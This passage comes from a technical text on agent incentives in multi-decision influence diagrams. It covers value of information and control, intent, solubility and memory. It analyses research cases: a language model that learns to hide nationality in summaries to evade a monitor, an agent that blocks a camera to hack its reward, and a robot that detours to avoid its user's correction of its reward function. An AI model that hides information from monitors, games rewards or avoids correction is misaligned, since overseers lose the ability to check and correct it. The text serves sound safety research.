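When using the sensor carries no utility penalty, the agent already has all the influence over X that it can benefit from, so more influence has no value. When the penalty is 0.6, the agent leaves the sensor off, although it would still benefit from the reading.

The last row also shows why it matters whether the other rules can change. One optimal policy leaves the sensor off and always answers 0. If that rule at D' stays fixed, control of X is worth nothing, because the agent never uses the reading. If D' can adapt, control is worth 0.5. In general, holding the other rules at an optimal policy can understate the value of control but never overstate it, because both calculations start from the same best utility and joint optimisation gives the agent more ways to use that control. Holding the other rules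 fixed can only overstate the value of information, because it stops the other decisions from adapting to the loss of that information.

### The condition on intent

An incentive describes what optimal policies have in common, while intent concerns why an agent chose one policy over another. Carey defines two versions of intent for a single decision, both comparing the agent's policy with a worse one. The agent has additive intent to influence X if the worse policy would do at least as well as the agent's own, provided X behaved as it does under the agent's policy. It has subtractive intent if its own policy would do no better than the worse one, provided X behaved as it does under the worse one. If no single variable is enough, both definitions use a smallest set of variables that is. The additive version is equivalent to earlier definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and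 colleagues. With one decision, both versions have the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive.

Carey and colleagues state a further condition for diagrams with several decisions. An agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to obtain an outcome only if a directed path runs from one of its decisions through the variable to the outcome, and every later decision on the path has a material observation on the path. They use this condition to motivate studying value of information and do not prove it.

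The condition gives the expected answer in the sensor problem, where the reading is material at D'. In the chain, X is never material at D', so the condition rules out intent. That is right for an agent that always chooses 1 at D', but not for one that chooses 1 at D and copies X at D'. The definition allows this agent's policy to be compared with one that chooses 0 at D and also copies X, which earns 0 but would earn 1 if X were guaranteed to be 1. The agent therefore has additive intent to influence X, although observing X has no value. The condition is better understood as a limit on the intent that all optimal policies share.

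Even then, the condition can fail if an agent has duplicate sources of information. Suppose the sensor's reading appears on two identical displays, and the agent sees both at D' but not the reading itself. Losing one display would not lower the agent's expected utility, so neither is material. Every path from D through the reading to the utility passes through one of the displays, so the condition rules out intent. But the agent still switches on the sensor to get the reading. If the reading were guaranteed, leaving the sensor off and reporting what the displays show would be just as good, so the agent has additive intent under every optimal policy.

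The same problem affects the condition on corrective instructions, even with one decision, if an agent receives an instruction twice. Pruning avoids the problem because both displays of the instruction are requisite, like the two thermometers that always agree, so both paths remain. An analyst who wants to rule out intent common to all optimal policies should therefore check whether a path remains in the minimal reduction, rather than whether each observation is material in one particular model.

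### Which surviving paths are enough

The pruned tests are sound for A-optimal incentives and for value of control, but they are not complete. Suppose an agent chooses D, gets a receipt W that may show what it chose, and then chooses D' after forgetting D. The utility depends only on D and D', so the arrows are D → W → D' → U and D → U. Pruning keeps the link W → D' because W is evidence about D, so the graph passes the pruned tests for a control incentive on W at D, a response incentive on W at D', and value of control for W. But the agent can always fix the best pair of choices in advance and ignore the receipt, so no model on the graph has either incentive under every optimal policy, and controlling W has no value in any of them.

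This diagram is insoluble, and Lee and Bareinboim's stronger criterion shows that the receipt is worthless. The soundness arguments above work with any set of links that the agent can give up together without loss, so an analyst can get a sharper test by removing the links that criterion rules out and then looking for surviving paths.

Deriving completeness for soluble diagrams from the theorem on value of information is difficult because an observation can be valuable without the decision responding to it. Suppose X is a random key and S a hidden fair bit. The agent sees the key and the encrypted message O = X ⊕ S, and has to state S. It needs the key to decode the message. But if an intervention changes the key before encryption, the message changes too, and the agent decodes the same S, so its decision does not respond to X.

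The difficulty disappears if X can affect the decision only through its own information link. An intervention on X then leaves the agent's other observations unchanged. If the decision did not respond, the agent could replace X with a constant and do equally well, so observing X would have no value. In a soluble graph, the value-of-information theorem therefore implies that a surviving link from such a chance node admits an A-optimal response incentive.

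In 2022, Van Merwijk and colleagues left value of control, instrumental control incentives and response incentives in problems with several decisions to future work. No complete criterion appears to have followed for the versions that hold under every optimal policy, even for soluble diagrams. A proof for control would have to make each later decision on the path pass on what it receives, as the trees of systems do for information. It would also have to ensure that D's influence on X affects what those decisions can achieve.

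## Decision problems unrolled over time

A reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly in the same environment. Researchers unroll its decision problem into an influence diagram by drawing a separate copy of each variable for every time step. Whether the unrolled diagram is soluble depends mainly on what the agent observes and remembers.

### Three versions of a two-step problem

The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of one with three states and two actions. In the notation used so far, the states are S₁, S₂ and S₃, and the actions are decisions D₁ and D₂. S₂ and S₃ determine the rewards R₂ and R₃, respectively. The versions below differ only in their information links.

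| What the agent observes at D₂ | Soluble? | What the theorem on value of information settles |
|---|---|---|
| The state S₂ | Yes | Both observations can have value |
| A partial signal O₂ of the state | No | Nothing, because it doesn't apply |
| O₂, the earlier signal O₁ and the choice at D₁ | Yes | Every signal can have value, but the theorem doesn't cover the link from D₁ |

When the agent observes S₂, the solubility test is whether the policy node Π₁ has an open path to R₃ given D₂ and S₂. Every path from Π₁ to R₃ leaves S₂ along an outgoing arrow, so S₂ blocks it. The agent can therefore choose its rule for D₂ first, even though it has forgotten S₁ and D₁. Remembering them would not help, because pruning would delete the links from S₁ and D₁ to D₂.

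This result assumes the agent knows how the environment works. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons without knowing which one opens a door. If it then sees only that the door is still closed, and doesn't remember which button it pressed, it should press the right button if its rule at D₁ was to press the left, and the left if its rule was to press the right. Its best rule at D₂ therefore depends on its rule at D₁. In the graph, the unknown mechanism is a hidden parent of both S₂ and S₃, and observing S₂ opens a path through it. The diagram becomes soluble again if the robot remembers the first state and action. Everitt and colleagues draw memory links of this kind whenever the agent is uncertain about its environment or rewards.

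With partial signals and no memory, the path Π₁ → D₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ is open because the agent doesn't observe S₂. The opposite order of decisions fails because of the path Π₂ → D₂ → S₃ → R₃. Pruning deletes nothing, so it can't make the diagram soluble, and the agent can't rely on backward induction to find its best policy. The pig breeder without records faces a problem of this kind. A nonrequisite observation still has no value, and the pruned tests can still rule out response and control incentives that hold under every optimal policy. Both signals can have value because their control and info paths avoid the other decision.

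Full memory gives the diagram perfect recall, which makes it soluble. A link can make the best policy easier to find without improving that policy, as the link from D₁ to D₂ does here. This link has no value, because the agent can work out its earlier choice from O₁. But deleting it makes the diagram insoluble, because the agent then has to know its rule at D₁ to work out that choice.

### Bounded memory

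The number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable, so practical agents have to store less than the full history. If signals and actions each have two possible values, the agent has 524,288 possible histories by its tenth decision.

One approach is to have the agent remember only the most recent steps. In a three-step problem, an agent that remembers one step back knows O₂, D₂ and O₃ at its last decision. It has forgotten O₁ and D₁, which affected the hidden states, so the path from Π₁ through those states to the last reward is open and the diagram is insoluble. With a longer memory, the same problem arises at a later step unless the forgotten steps no longer matter.

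Another approach is to store a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent knows how the environment works, it can update these probabilities from its last action and the new signal, without using the rule that chose the action. An analyst can then redraw the diagram with belief states in place of the hidden states. The new diagram has the same form as the version with an observed state, so it is soluble. This works only if the belief state summarizes the history exactly. A node labelled "memory" would not be enough, because the solubility test has to allow for every function that could produce its contents, including ones that discard important information.

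The agent may also choose what to store. Farquhar and colleagues built such a problem to test MONA, which replaces the rewards of later steps with an overseer's estimate. A language model reads a loan application and writes a summary, then uses only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. The reward for the second step is 1 if the decision matches a label and −1 otherwise. The labels follow the applicant's finances in 70% of cases and nationality in every case. A monitor penalises summaries that refer to nationality.

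Without using nationality, the agent can earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average at the second step. If it hides the nationality in the summary and reads it correctly afterwards, it can earn 1. Seeing the nationality when it writes the summary is therefore worth up to 0.6, provided the monitor doesn't notice. This is another form of the earlier signalling game, and it too is insoluble because the best way to read a summary depends on the code used to write it. In the experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode nationality secretly. MONA did not, because it gave the summary no credit for the reward at the second step.

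### An agent that takes suggestions

van Merwijk and colleagues apply their theorem to an agent that a human supervises. At each step the human sees the state and suggests an action Hᵢ. The agent sees only this suggestion when it chooses Dᵢ. The human's preferences P affect both the suggestions and the rewards, but the agent doesn't observe them. The authors treat the human's rule as fixed, so the suggestions are chance nodes. They conclude that each suggestion can have positive value, in support of an earlier claim that such an agent can learn about its reward from human orders.

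However, the theorem requires a soluble diagram, and this one is insoluble. At D₂ the agent knows H₂ but not S₂, so the path Π₁ → D₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ is open. Reversing the order of the decisions doesn't help, because Π₂ → D₂ → S₃ → R₃ is open when the agent knows only D₁ and H₁. The human suggests an action for the state the agent has already reached, so the best response to "turn left" may depend on how the agent chose its previous turn.

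The conclusion is still correct, because the suggestions have suitable paths that avoid the other decision. For the first suggestion, H₁, the info path is H₁ ← P → R₂ and the control path is D₁ → S₂ → R₂. Let P be a fair coin, let H₁ copy P, and let S₂ copy D₁. The reward R₂ is 1 if S₂ equals P and 0 otherwise, and D₂ has only one option. The agent earns 1 by following the suggestion and 0.5 on average without seeing it, so the suggestion is worth 0.5. The same construction one step later makes H₂ valuable at D₂.

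This doesn't show that the agent would use suggestions to learn about preferences. The suggestion also has the info path H₁ ← S₁ → S₂ → R₂, so it could be valuable simply because the human can see the state and the agent can't. An agent that already knew what the human wanted might still need the suggestion to learn about the state. The criterion for value of information doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

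In a variant called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human also acts on the environment, which adds an arrow from each Hᵢ to the next state. An extra arrow cannot close an open path, so the diagram remains insoluble. The model above still works, since the next state need not depend on the human's action. But the new arrow gives the agent another reason to watch the human. Suppose a table moves only when the human and the agent push it the same way, and the human pushes left or right at random. Seeing the human's choice is then worth 0.5, even though it reveals nothing about preferences.

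Fixing the human's rule also leaves out teaching, in which a human who wants the agent to succeed might choose actions that make the preferences easier to infer. If the analyst instead treats the human and agent as a team that chooses its rules together, Hᵢ becomes a decision. The team then has to agree on what a suggestion means, and the theorem no longer covers the link from Hᵢ to Dᵢ, even if the agent has full memory.

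### Two ways to return to one decision

Both shortcuts mentioned earlier, treating the whole policy as one decision and fixing the rules at later steps, let an analyst apply the single-decision criteria of Everitt and colleagues.

A small example shows what each method loses. A parcel is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a robot knows which one. At D₁ the robot enters one room and earns 1 if the parcel is there. If not, at D₂ it can stop or try the other room, where finding the parcel earns 0.6. At D₂ it sees whether it has the parcel and where it is, so the diagram is soluble.

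Under the best policy, the robot goes straight to the parcel and earns 1. It never has to search a second room, so the policy remains optimal even if it would have the robot stop after a wrong guess. The value of knowing the parcel's location at D₁ depends on which rule the analyst fixes for later decisions.

| Rule at D₂ after a wrong guess | Best expected reward with the location | Best expected reward without it | Value of the location |
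|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try the other room | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The joint value is 0.2, because a robot that lost the information would search both rooms. Backward induction gives this value because it finds the rule of trying the other room, which is best whatever the robot did first. In any soluble diagram where the first decision in time comes first in the solution order, fixing all later rules by backward induction gives the correct joint value at that decision, because those rules remain optimal when the agent loses an observation there. An analyst who instead copies the later rules from a trained policy may copy responses to situations that the policy never reaches.

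Treating the policy as one decision avoids this problem, because the agent chooses all its rules together. The new decision node has arrows to D₁ and D₂, which become ordinary nodes that apply the chosen rules. But the agent chooses its policy before it learns where the parcel is, so the new decision has no observations. The diagram therefore has no response incentive, although every optimal policy makes the robot's first move respond to the parcel's location. For the same reason, an analyst who wants to know whether an agent will respond to a shutdown button has to examine the individual rules in the policy.

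The redrawn graph can also admit a control incentive that the original problem rules out. In the chain D → X → D' → U from the previous section, the agent can always choose 1 at D' and ignore X. If the policy is treated as one decision, a directed path still runs from it through D, X and D' to the utility, so the single-decision test admits a control incentive on X. The completeness proof uses a model in which D' must copy X, but in the original problem the policy could specify any rule at D'. The test remains sound for such redrawn problems, but it is no longer complete.

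### Drawing the boundary of a Q-learner

An analyst also has to decide what counts as the agent. In Carey's example of a Q-learner, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward, redrawing the agent's boundary turns a control incentive into a side effect. To add some numbers, suppose one action leads to a good state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4. The good state gives a reward of 1, and any other state gives 0.

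If the agent is the whole learner, it chooses the first action. Replacing the next state with the one the other action would have produced would lower the agent's expected reward from 0.9 to 0.4, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, 0.9 for the first action and 0.4 for the second. The estimate depends on the current state and action, so changing the next state has no effect on it. The control incentive disappears, but the system still chooses the first action and affects the world in the same way. Checking for an impact incentive can still reveal this effect.

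This example limits what an analyst can conclude from the absence of control incentives on later states under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds an optimal policy for the original problem if the overseer's estimate equals the future reward that an optimal policy would obtain. If the original reward has a loophole, this estimate includes the benefit of exploiting it.

In one of their experiments, a simulated agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, although the designers want only one box there. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can get more reward by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in every box. If the overseer's estimates came from the best policy for this faulty reward, a MONA agent would also learn to block the camera, even though its diagram would still show no control incentive on later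 states. In the experiment, the estimates came from a policy that did what the designers wanted, with some random error added, and the MONA agent did not block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking over several steps could return when the overseer's approval depended on an action's outcomes, so they advise against basing approval on them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the original contrast between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning and adds several ways to learn the approval signal. Its aim is to find out how much approval can depend on outcomes before MONA turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning, a question the original paper left open.

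Even independent approval doesn't guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent might take the first step of a reward hack because that step scores well by itself, and then exploit the situation later. Without a control incentive, the agent has no reason to plan the hack in advance, but it can still begin one by chance.

### When later steps pursue another objective

All the multi-decision results so far assume that the same objective governs every decision. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent whose reward function can change while it operates. In their reward-tampering example, a robot can gather rocks or diamonds. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. If the robot passes its user, the user corrects the function. The robot can also reach controls that change the function directly.

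An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive has a reason to tamper with its reward function. It sets the controls so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and then gathers both. One proposed remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from making a future function give more reward. But its later choices will follow whatever function is in place at the time, so its behaviour depends on whether it anticipates this.

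Suppose the current function assigns a value of 1 to gathering rocks and 0 to gathering diamonds. The robot can take a direct route past the user or lose 0.1 by taking a detour that avoids the correction.

| What the agent assumes about its later choices | Predicted value of the direct route | Predicted value of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will follow the reward function in place at the time | 0 | 0.9 | Detour |
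| They will still follow the current reward function | 1 | 0.9 | Direct route |

The agent that anticipates its later choices avoids the user so that it will keep gathering rocks. The agent that ignores the change has no incentive to avoid the user, so it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

The relevant path runs from the first decision to the future reward function, then to the second decision and its outcome. The link from the new reward function to the second decision should not be pruned, because the function determines the second decision's objective. Pruning could delete the link if both decisions served the same objective and the function carried no useful information about the outcome. Everitt and colleagues therefore draw an agent that anticipates the change in its reward function as several agents, one for each time step. The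 first can influence the second's objective but cannot choose its decision rule. An agent that ignores the change plans as if it could choose all the decision rules to serve its current objective.

Ignoring later changes to the reward function removes an agent's reason to influence it only if two conditions hold. First, the function must not directly affect the environment. Otherwise a robot, for example, might change its function to persuade people to cooperate with it. Second, the agent's current assessment of an outcome must not depend on which function is in place later. For an anticipating agent, the function must also carry no useful information about how the environment works, or the agent could have a reason to change it to gain information. If all three conditions hold, the anticipating agent's only possible reason to influence the function is to preserve it.

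Neither design is better in every case. An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function protects the function from accidental damage, while an agent that ignores such changes lets its user correct it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce the second kind of agent, because it evaluates each action as if the agent will next take the action its current estimates rank best. Some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the next action the agent actually takes, may produce the first.

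Present and future choices can also conflict when the reward function stays the same. Suppose a person values an immediate reward in full but every future reward at half its face value. Today the person prefers 15 in two days to 10 tomorrow, since these are worth 7.5 and 5. Tomorrow the 10 will be immediate and worth its full value, while the 15 will still be worth 7.5, so the person will take the 10. A person who anticipates this may want to remove the earlier option today.

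### Recurring models and software

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) proposes a framework for decision problems unrolled over time, including ones where discount rates vary. An analyst specifies the causal model for one period and repeats it. The model can include how an agent forms memories, instead of assuming that the agent maintains correct beliefs about hidden states. It can therefore represent an agent that must weigh the benefit of better information against the resources needed to store it.

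Their introductory example is a consumer who divides money between two periods. To add numbers, suppose the consumer has 180, earns 5% interest on savings and receives no later income. Utility is the logarithm of spending, and the consumer multiplies second-period utility by 0.8. In the second period, the consumer should spend everything that remains. We can then work backwards to the first period, where the best choice is to spend 100 and save 80, which leaves 84 for the second.

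This example also shows that an analyst cannot always apply the usual pruning test unchanged. Second-period utility depends only on how much the consumer spends then, so once we know that amount, savings provide no further information about utility, and the test would delete the link from savings to spending. But savings limit how much the consumer can spend. Benthall and Lujan's models allow such constraints, whereas an ordinary influence diagram gives a decision the same options in every situation. To use the ordinary test, the analyst would have to redraw the problem so that the options are always the same and savings help determine what happens when the consumer tries to spend too much.

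Benthall and Lujan are implementing their framework in an open-source package called scikit-agent. For ordinary influence diagrams, *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that finds optimal policies, calculates the effects of interventions and constructs relevance graphs. An analyst can unroll a problem, enter its arrows and check the relevance graph for cycles to see whether the diagram is soluble. The library also tests for value of information, value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives. Van Merwijk and colleagues extended the value-of-information test to several decisions, but the package page for the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID*, at version 0.8.2, still describes its incentive analysis as for single-decision diagrams.
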